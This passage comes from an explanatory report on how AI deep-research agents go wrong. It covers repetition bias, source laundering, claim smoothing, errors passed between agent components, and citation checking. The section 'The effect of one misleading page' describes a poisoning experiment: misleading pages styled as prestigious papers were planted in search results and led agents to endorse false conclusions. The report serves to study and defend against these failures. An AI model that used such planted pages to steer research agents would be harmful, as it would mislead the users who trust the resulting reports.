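| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had only the reports to go on. Believing a single report therefore isn't necessarily a fault here, but believing a claim more readily because the same report appears three times is. That increase was large for the two small models and could be due to chance for the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro made full use of the note, but an agent searching the live web wouldn't be given one.

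Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information swayed models more than attributing it to a second source did. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts from fictional sources. The models generally preferred information from government agencies to information from newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the prompt showed the same social media user's information twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When the prompt showed the information once and attributed it to two users, the models still preferred the government's. Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough.

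Newer models are less likely to present a weakly sourced claim as established. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses 100 sets of five pages about fictional subjects. In each set, every page depends on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established in 96 of the 100 cases, GPT-4o in 72 and GPT-5.5 in none.

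Some models scored well because they noticed the admission of guesswork, not because they traced the sources. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which all pages had the same neutral wording, and only the citations between them showed whether they had one origin or two. Of the 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the difference. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a perfect score in the first test, did so in 53 of 100 cases with one origin and 62 of 100 with two.

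GPT Researcher's configuration guide now lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini as the default models, but the test included neither. Even GPT-5.5 had an advantage it would often lack on the web, because every page in the test showed which other page it relied on.

An agent that recognises a weak origin also has to keep that judgement available when it writes. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when it answered from its own written briefing, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching its own verdict to the briefing cut this to 3. Agents that write from summaries, such as GPT Researcher, have the same weakness, so when a page merely repeats another one, its summary has to record that.

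### The effect of one misleading page

False information can get into a report without being repeated. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues set a false conclusion for each of 100 report-writing tasks and checked it by hand against authoritative sources. They then added misleading pages supporting that conclusion to the agent's search results, without publishing anything on the open web. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

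Without the misleading pages, none of the reports reached the false conclusions. With one such page, an average of 54.7% did. The figure was 61.0% with three pages and 58.3% with five.

These results fit badly with the idea that agents follow the most frequent information, since an agent that did so should resist one page much better than five. However, some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, and genuine pages rarely deny something nobody has heard of. If one page makes a claim and 19 others don't mention it, the agent finds one source for the claim and none against it, so counting sources offers no protection, even if the agent reads many more pages.

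Moving the misleading pages from the top of the search results to the bottom lowered the average only slightly, from 66.2% to 64.5%. Timing had a much larger effect. When the pages appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. When the pages appeared early, the agent's later research probably displaced or contradicted some of the false evidence.

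The agents responded to signs of source quality. Pages that resembled academic papers misled them in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Pages attributed to prestigious institutions misled them in 61.0%, compared with 46.2% for obscure institutions. Relying on these signs is sensible if they are genuine, but here they came from the misleading pages themselves.

Google's Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable. When given three misleading pages, it adopted 54% of the false conclusions if the pages were attributed to a prestigious source, but only 8% if they were attributed to an obscure one. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the pages through Gemini's interface for users' own documents, which may have made the agent rely on them more than on ordinary search results.

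Zhu and colleagues also had five language models with web search check each misleading page, and kept only the pages that all five classified as misleading. Because of this selection, the result does not measure how often the models detect misleading pages, but it does show that they could recognise these particular pages when checking them was the whole task. When three of the same models ran the research agents, however, they endorsed the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports if prestigious-looking papers supported those conclusions.

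The team then tried two defences on DeerFlow, where the rate without any defence was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. An instruction to verify important claims lowered it to between 37% and 57%. A second agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both gave 15% to 62%, and for one model the combination was worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched a collection that still contained the misleading pages, so it could find them and take them as confirmation. A check is likely to work better if it uses evidence that the original agent didn't use.

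The experiment measures how agents react to a convincing false page, not how often they encounter one. The rate of false conclusions in ordinary use is presumably much lower than 54.7%, but agents evidently don't reliably reject such a page when they encounter it.

### Choosing better sources

Developers can give agents a ranking of sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses one for grading, which puts official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. It also favours recent sources for facts that change quickly. Such a ranking would keep a blogger's guess from outweighing a measurement. But for the driving charge, it would probably put the city's own publications near the top, even though the city benefits if the charge looks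 successful.

GPT Researcher has an optional step in which a model selects sources for quality. The configuration guide says this step improves the selection, but it is off by default because it adds cost and time. In the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developers say that they use AI to rank "the most relevant and accurate information", but they don't explain how the AI assesses accuracy.

Users can also add scholarly indexes such as OpenAlex and PubMed Central to the web search. For the question about fine particles, one such index may be more useful than another 20 web pages, because it can find work that isn't based on the city's press release. But two academic studies aren't fully independent if both use readings from the same faulty sensor.

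Another option is to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain and 14% when they were reworded, and it accepted only 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. When the rewrites contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. The method also doesn't help against outlets that coordinate on a false story without copying one another.

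Existing tests of research agents would miss much of this. *Super Research* (2026) penalises reports that rely on a single document throughout, but a report that cites 15 reprints of the same text at different web addresses would probably look well sourced. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

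## Turning retrieved pages into a report

An agent can find the right pages and still write a wrong report, because a fact can change each time a model rewrites it. The table tracks the city's nitrogen dioxide figure through a hypothetical run in which the agent also reads a traffic survey.

| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| City's page | Roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 12% in the first year. | |
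| Note | Nitrogen dioxide fell by 12% after the charge began. | "Roadside" and "first year" are gone |
| Draft | The charge cut air pollution by 12%. | One pollutant has become all air pollution, and the charge has become the cause |
| Final sentence | By cutting traffic by 18%, the charge reduced air pollution by 12%. | The sentence merges two findings and cites only the traffic survey |

The error looks different depending on which texts a checker compares. Someone comparing the draft with the note will object to "air pollution" but can't tell that the note left out the word "roadside". Someone comparing the final sentence with the traffic survey will find no pollution figure in the survey and may conclude that the model invented the 12%.

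*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found similar chains in real runs. In one, a search tool wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases, although none of the pages it summarised mentioned this. A research agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles, and the writing agent included both in the report. In another run, a research agent invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The writing agent condensed the procedure into a vaguer sentence, which made the invention harder to spot.

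### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Models often strengthen a finding even when they summarise a single text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, analysed about 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries written by people. A change of tense can be enough to turn a finding about one city into a general rule, as when "the charge reduced nitrogen dioxide" becomes "driving charges reduce nitrogen dioxide".

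A research agent also has to combine texts that disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use the term "smoothing" for a particular way in which this goes wrong. A smoothed claim meets three conditions:

- It states a conclusion that the agent drew from a body of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of the conclusion.
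- The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

A report might conclude that charging people to drive in cities reduces air pollution, and cite two cities where nitrogen dioxide fell. Elsewhere, it might cite a study of a third city where nitrogen dioxide didn't change. A fact-checker who compared the conclusion only with its own two citations could approve it, because the contrary evidence is cited in a different sentence.

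To detect this, Singha Roy and colleagues compare each conclusion with everything the report cites:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any qualifications.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, while another searches them for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Models group the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
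4. GPT-5 identifies the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, and scores the conclusion accordingly.

A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and a 2 means it needs an extra caveat. A 3 means an important element, such as its scope or confidence, has to change. A 4 means the conclusion has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. The team regards conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading.

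They tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, the largest benchmark, which has 65 questions about AI research. Each system produced 404 to 445 conclusions. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used their makers' web search tools.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages the agent opened |
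|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | Unknown |

At least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more on every benchmark. Gemini did worst throughout and wrote the longest reports, with a median of 4,860 words on ResearcherBench compared with Luna's 1,828. It drew on about 39 documents per report, compared with Luna's nine. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but the number of documents made almost no difference for any one system, so limiting an agent to fewer sources is unlikely to help.

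The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions themselves. GPT-5's scores were within a point of the first researcher's on 93% of them, and the two researchers' scores were about as close to each other. But the first researcher agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more. The first researcher also gave Luna higher scores on average than GPT-5 did, and Gemini lower ones, so GPT-5's scores probably exaggerate the gap between Luna and Gemini.

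Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. In "unsupported composition", an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. In one report, an agent recommended three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and claimed that together they would prevent any sharp rise in delays. The sources had shown savings from each technique alone, in particular settings. The sentence about traffic and air pollution has the same fault. In "scope expansion", an agent presents a result from one setting as a general rule. In "premature closure", an agent treats a question as settled when the evidence leaves it open. For example, one agent wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

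When a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the question presupposes a winner, and agents sometimes drop qualifications to justify their choice. For example, asking "Is the driving charge or the new bus fleet the better way to clean the air?" is riskier than asking for the evidence on each.

Agents also leave out qualifications because they never see them. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. The figures for the Claude models are less certain because Anthropic's search tool returns page content encrypted, so the models may have read more than the logs record. An agent can also miss qualifications on pages it opens. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns only what is relevant to QUEST's stated goal, and it may leave out the sentence that limits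 a finding.

### Tracing an error to the responsible component

Smoothing scores show that a conclusion is too strong, but not which part of the system made it so. Hirsch and colleagues investigated where this happens in MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. All three divide the work between several agents: searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

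The method treats an agent's input as correct and tests only what the agent did with it. For each sentence the agent wrote, a model searches that input for supporting passages. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. If full support depends on passages that have no citation, the error is "uncited input reliance". A sentence that has no citation, though its supporting passages do, is an "uncited output". If a sentence has citations but omits a source it depends on, its citations are "insufficient".

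The software traces a faulty sentence in a finished report backwards, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator reported its input correctly, the software tests the agent that supplied that input. It continues until it finds a mistake or reaches the original web page. The table, based on 20 questions, shows how often each component made mistakes in a sample of its sentences and how many errors in final reports the software traced to it.

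| System | Component | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summarising one page | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
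| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summarising one page | 14.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

The orchestrator was most often at fault for errors in the final report, even in AI-Q, where the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the software traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the software attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The shares in the last column therefore probably understate the role of the earlier agents.

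Many of the orchestrators' errors were also fairly mild. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and 99% in MS-Agent were citation problems. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't look up. In TrajectoryKit, however, 95% were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attributed to a real source that didn't contain it.

TrajectoryKit runs entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a small model, while the other two use GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 as orchestrators. Model strength probably explains much of the difference, although the team didn't test this by swapping the models. They compared the automatic labels with human ones for 50 AI-Q sentences, and 76% matched. That agreement is high enough to identify the main source of problems, but too low to establish small differences between components.

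### How early errors carry forward

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined whole runs, including the plan and the searches. They split each run into single claims and actions, and the user's question into separate conditions. They then sorted the errors into the four categories of their PING taxonomy: propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding. The table applies these categories to the driving charge and gives the range of results across the agents tested.

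| Category | Example | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: fabrication | The agent gives a figure that none of its pages contain | 9.8% to 15.1% of claims |
| Grounding: misattribution | The agent cites a page that doesn't support the claim, though another page it found does | 7.5% to 21.4% of claims |
| Noise-induced | The agent finds a page about the electric buses but doesn't use it | Score of 0.10 to 0.48 |
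| Intent: neglected condition | The user asks about shops in the centre, and the agent never looks into them | 4.2% to 28.5% of conditions |
| Intent: deviation | The agent researches parking fees instead of the charge | 0.4% to 3.9% of actions |
| Propagation | The agent wrongly notes that fine particles fell, then searches for the reason | 0.2% to 1.8% of actions |

The noise score ranges from 0 to 1 but isn't a percentage. It rises when an agent ignores large, highly relevant groups of passages while using less relevant ones.

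The agents were Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and an open-source agent from Salesforce. No agent was best in every category. Perplexity fabricated the least, OpenAI neglected the fewest conditions, and Salesforce neglected the most. Grok doesn't display its planning, so the ranges for intent and propagation cover only the other five.

These rates are higher than a typical user should expect, because Zhan and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty. They ran GPT Researcher and another open-source agent, MiroThinker, on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 that produced the most errors. They added 25 questions that they had altered to have no correct answer. They used GPT Researcher only to select the questions, so they report no error rates for it.

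To see how errors carry forward, the team linked each unsupported claim or misguided action to any earlier one it followed from. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their work for this. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain happened in the first third of the run. In Salesforce, fewer chains began early, and more than 40% of the errors came in the last third.

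This is compatible with the propagation rates of under 2%, because those count only actions, such as a search based on a false premise, while the chains also include claims that follow logically from earlier unsupported claims. An agent that repeats its mistake in different words will also produce a chain, so the chains don't prove that preventing the first error would have prevented the rest.

Agents also used far fewer retrieved passages in the later stages, even when the search results became more relevant. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, misleading pages had the most influence when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Those pages gave a definite answer to the main question, whereas late results in an ordinary run may often repeat what the agent already has. That would explain some of the difference, but neither experiment tested it.

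Zhan and colleagues also found that agents neglect information that appears in few places. Among the most relevant quarter of passage groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. If this reflects a real preference, agents are more likely to leave out a single remark about electric buses than a 12% figure that appears on ten pages. However, the preference for repeated information may be weaker than it appears, because the method counts a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which gives large groups more chances to count.

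### Where most errors enter

The three studies seem to disagree about the main source of errors. Hirsch and colleagues trace most errors to the agents that write and finalise the report. Zhan and colleagues find that many chains of error begin early in the research. Singha Roy and colleagues find that agents draw conclusions from sources they have barely opened. Much of this disagreement arises because the teams could observe different things.

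Hirsch and colleagues had complete logs, so they could compare every agent's output with its exact input. But they examined only sentences that had been written, so their method can't assign responsibility for a topic that the planner left out. They also counted a missing citation as an error, which greatly increased the share of errors attributed to the orchestrators.

Zhan and colleagues compared the agent's actions with the user's question, so they could detect when the agent neglected one of the question's conditions. For the commercial agents, though, they could see only the steps shown in the web interface, not the notes or drafts that the companies keep hidden. An error that arose in a hidden draft would first become visible in the final report.

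Singha Roy and colleagues compared finished conclusions directly with the cited documents, without intermediate notes. Their method can detect a conclusion that its own citations support but other cited sources undermine, which the other two methods would usually miss. It can't show whether a missing qualification was lost during note-taking or the writer chose to omit it.

Errors seem to enter mainly when a model combines several sources. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the components that worked on one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their outputs, while every other component made mistakes in at least 16.8%. This fits the finding that agents often merge separate results into a conclusion that nobody tested.

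GPT Researcher's original design summarises each page separately and then joins the summaries, so the joining step is probably the weaker one. The page summaries may still lose qualifications. The grading prompt in Hirsch and colleagues' study counts a sentence as fully supported if the source backs most of its information, so a summary that drops the word "roadside" could well pass.

### Remedies for the notes and the final text

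The most promising remedy is to have the writing model reread the full sources with explicit instructions to keep the qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues tested these two parts separately by having Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 ResearcherBench questions. For some reports, they turned off web search and supplied the full text of every document the original report had cited. For some reports, they told the model to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more for smoothing.

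| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| With instructions only | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| With full documents only | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| With both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Giving the model whole pages and prompting it to report limitations works much better than doing either alone. A model that has seen only a short extract can't report limitations that appear elsewhere on the page, and a model with the whole page may not mention them unless prompted. In one case, the original report advised against permanently freezing the parts of an AI model that store old knowledge, although its sources included evidence that freezing works. With both measures, the report presented freezing as one of several options.

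Some of the improvement may be superficial. The instructions closely resemble the scoring criteria, so cautious wording alone could have lowered the scores. The reports written with both measures were also 30% to 40% longer. The team didn't check whether the conclusions in these reports were more often true.

The cited documents came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5, so rereading them all takes a lot of compute. Revising the draft using only the extracted evidence for and against each conclusion took 11,000 and 65,000 tokens. Experts wrote the quality criteria used to grade these revisions, and the original reports had scored 68.3 and 64.4 on the same criteria.

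| Material for the revision | Gain for Luna | Gain for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Full cited documents | 4.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Extracted evidence only | 4.4 points | 12.0 points |

The model gained very little from rereading its own draft without new material, so a prompt like "check your report" will probably achieve little. Repeated revision also carries risks. The full title of *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes research agents as "unreliable at multi-turn report revision". A user who asks for several rounds of changes should recheck the citations in the last version, including those in passages that were correct before.

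Quoting addresses an earlier stage, when a model paraphrases a page into a note. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator raw extracts from the pages cited in its notes, instead of the notes themselves. In a separate test, they kept the notes and added one instruction to the prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." They tested both changes on 50 questions. The table shows how many of the sentences needing a citation had adequate support, and how many of the citations were relevant to their sentences.

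| Version of AI-Q | Sentences with adequate support | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction against uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality score. The gains of about five points in supported sentences only slightly exceed the statistical uncertainty in each figure, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. The instruction seems to have worked as intended, since sentences that had lost their citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. A model can also satisfy such an instruction by omitting a true and important fact whose citation went missing earlier.

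An exact quotation can mislead if it is too short. For example, "Nitrogen dioxide fell by 12%" may be copied word for word from a page where the previous sentence limits the finding to roadside stations. When Hirsch and colleagues checked extracts against their pages, 3.8% of those in AI-Q and 6.4% of those in MS-Agent had lost necessary context. To guard against this, *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions from research papers, uses prompts that forbid paraphrase and require complete sentences or paragraphs. One prompt also calls for the preceding sentences that introduce the topic or method, and any concluding sentences that interpret the result.

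*VeriTrace* stores a word-for-word quotation from each page a model reads, along with the model's summary, the page's address and the criterion the finding addresses. A planning model later links each point in a section to two to five of these records, and the model that writes the section sees only the records for its own points. This should make it harder to cite the wrong page. However, citation accuracy was no better than that of WebWeaver, which used a different model, and the team didn't test the effect of the quotations separately. They acknowledge that claims can still differ from the sources they cite, and recommend that people check the reports before using them in medicine, law or finance.

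## Checking that cited pages support the claims

Citation accuracy measures how well the pages a report cites support its claims. A reader can check it using only the report and those pages. This check can't show that a supported claim is true, and it skips claims that have no citation, but it catches many of the errors an agent makes when turning pages into notes and notes into a report.

### The procedure

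1. Split the report into claims. A sentence such as "traffic fell by 18% and shops kept their customers" contains two, and a page may support only one of them.
2. Pair each claim with the page or pages it cites.
3. Open each link.
4. Judge whether the page is relevant to the claim.
5. Judge support by finding the passage that the claim depends on and comparing the two. The figure, the place, the period and any statement about causes all have to match.

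Pairing claims with citations is hard because agents often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. This is a reasonable guess at what the agent meant, but it wrongly fails the earlier sentences when only the last one came from the cited page. Citation numbers can also be ambiguous in an agent's working notes. In the AI-Q system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, each research note has its own numbered source list, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another.

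Judging relevance separately takes little time and helps to show what went wrong. An irrelevant page suggests that the agent attached the wrong link, while a relevant page that lacks the claimed fact suggests that the agent misread the page or embellished what it says. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that citations can look valid without supporting their claims because retrieval software picks passages that are similar in meaning to a query, and such passages needn't support any particular conclusion.

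Judging whether a page supports a claim is the slowest part of checking a citation. Hirsch and colleagues told their human checkers to search each source for paraphrases of the claim's key terms, because the agent might have reworded the passage. A checker who searches only for the claim's exact words will reject some claims that the page supports.

### Cases that need a rule

A cited page may support only part of a sentence. If the sentence combines two facts, the checker can split it and judge each fact separately. Splitting doesn't help with a single claim that is too broad, such as "the charge cut air pollution by 12%". The safest rule is to count such a claim as unsupported but label it "partly supported", so that readers can see how much the score depends on the rule. Some automatic checks are more lenient. A grading prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents,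 accepts a citation if the source backs "some key points" of the statement, so the pollution claim would probably pass.

Some claims need more than one citation. Suppose a report states that a city bought more electric buses than its neighbour, citing one page for the city's number and another for the neighbour's. The pages support the claim only when taken together. Onweller and colleagues score every pair of claim and page separately, so this claim could fail twice. It makes more sense to judge whether the cited pages together support the claim, and then to check that each page contributes something. Without the second check, an agent could add irrelevant links to a good citation and keep the same score.

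A link may fail because the site removed the page or because the agent invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of invented addresses at 3% to 13%. A copy in a web archive proves that the page existed, and the checker can judge the claim against that copy. If there is no copy, the claim should stay in the denominator of citation accuracy, because a reader can't verify it. For example, if an agent cites one page per claim and invents 10% of the addresses, and the remaining pages support 80% of their claims, its citation accuracy is 72%. Leaving out the claims with invented addresses would raise it to 80%.

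The checker can't open some cited pages. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* distinguishes missing pages from formats the software can't read, such as video, and from sites that block automated visitors. A person can often open the blocked pages. If nobody does, it's unknown whether they support their claims, so the result should be reported as a range. The lower figure counts every unread page as a failure, and the upper figure counts every one as a success.

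### One report, five scores

Suppose a short report on the driving charge makes ten claims, eight of them with citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The charge began in January. | City's page | Supported |
| 2. Roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 12% in the first year. | City's page | Supported |
| 3. Traffic in the centre fell by 18%. | Traffic survey | Supported |
| 4. The charge cut air pollution by 12%. | City's page | Partly supported |
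| 5. The city bought more electric buses than its neighbour. | One page from each city | Supported by the two pages together |
| 6. Night workers pay half price. | Transport department's page on the charge | Relevant, but mentions no discount |
| 7. Fine particles fell by 3%. | Journal article | Behind a paywall |
| 8. Shops in the centre kept their customers. | Business group's page | Dead link |
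| 9. Most residents now favour the charge. | None | No page to check |
| 10. Other cities plan similar charges. | None | No page to check |

The eight cited claims make nine claim-page pairs because claim 5 has two citations. The checker can open the page in seven of these pairs.

| What counts as a pass | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports at least part of the claim | 7 pairs with a readable page | 6 of 7 (86%) |
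| The cited pages together support the whole claim | 6 claims with readable pages | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The cited pages together support the whole claim | 8 cited claims | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| The cited pages together support the whole claim | All 10 claims | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| The page alone supports the whole claim | All 9 pairs | 3 of 9 (33%) |

The 50% figure is the citation accuracy. It would rise to 62.5%, or five out of eight, if someone with a subscription opened the journal article and found the 3% figure there. The 40% figure counts uncited claims as failures, which is harsh on statements that need no source. It is better to check uncited claims separately. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that the benchmark ReportBench does this.

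Repetition can also inflate a score. If the report restated claim 2 in its introduction and conclusion, with the same citation each time, six out of ten cited claims would pass. The score would rise from 50% to 60%, although the agent had found nothing new.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran this kind of check on 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent with web search and was told to cite in a fixed format and search to a minimum depth. The 130 questions came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, the live-web benchmark on which BrowseComp-Plus is based. A program that uses no language model extracted the claims and their links, and a language model then judged whether the cited pages were relevant and supported the claims.

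| Model | Questions with a validly cited answer | Working links | Relevant pages | Claims passing the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
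| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

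For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of cited claims passed the fact check. So a reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages will usually find nothing wrong, even if half of the report's cited claims fail the fact check.

The paper calls the last column "factual accuracy", but the grader only checks whether the cited page supports each claim, so a claim that accurately repeats a mistake on that page passes. The grader fails a claim if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

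Pixtral Large seems to do better than GPT-5.4, but its score covers only the one in six questions for which it produced valid citations. If the rest counted as zero, its score would be roughly 9%. The same adjustment would lower Claude Opus 4.5 to about 69%, which is still the best result.

The scores may be somewhat too low because the rule that extends a citation back over earlier sentences probably produces some false failures. The relevance grader was given only 5,000 characters of each page. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact check, but a similar limit would have made the grader miss facts further down a long page. However, Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the grader's judgements by hand and adjusted it accordingly.

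### More searching, fewer supported claims

GPT-5 Mini attached citations to 1,272 passages, more than any other model in the main comparison, and had the lowest fact-check score of the commercial models. Onweller and colleagues suspected that gathering more material makes citations less accurate. Comparing different companies' models can't settle this, so they varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that each of two models could make. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

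| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant, so the decline was specific to whether the pages supported the claims.

The paper describes the average fall as about 42%, meaning 42 percentage points. The average score fell from 79.3% to 37.3%, a relative drop of 53%. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Opus 4.6 lost 22.1. More than half of GPT-5.4's loss came between 2 and 10 calls and another third between 100 and 150, with little change in between. Opus 4.6 declined gradually up to about 50 calls and then almost levelled off.

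Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. A model that combines more passages has more opportunities to mix up facts or attach them to the wrong page. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that components working on one page at a time made fewer mistakes than the others. However, Singha Roy and colleagues found that the number of cited documents made almost no difference to how often a given system overstated its conclusions, though overstatement is a different kind of error.

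The experiment doesn't isolate overload, because an agent that searches more probably also writes a different report. After two calls, it may make a few simple claims taken directly from a page. After 150, it may make many comparisons that depend on several pages, and these can easily fail when the grader judges each page separately. Longer paragraphs with one citation at the end would also cause failures. A better test would keep the claims and the relevant pages the same and add only irrelevant pages.

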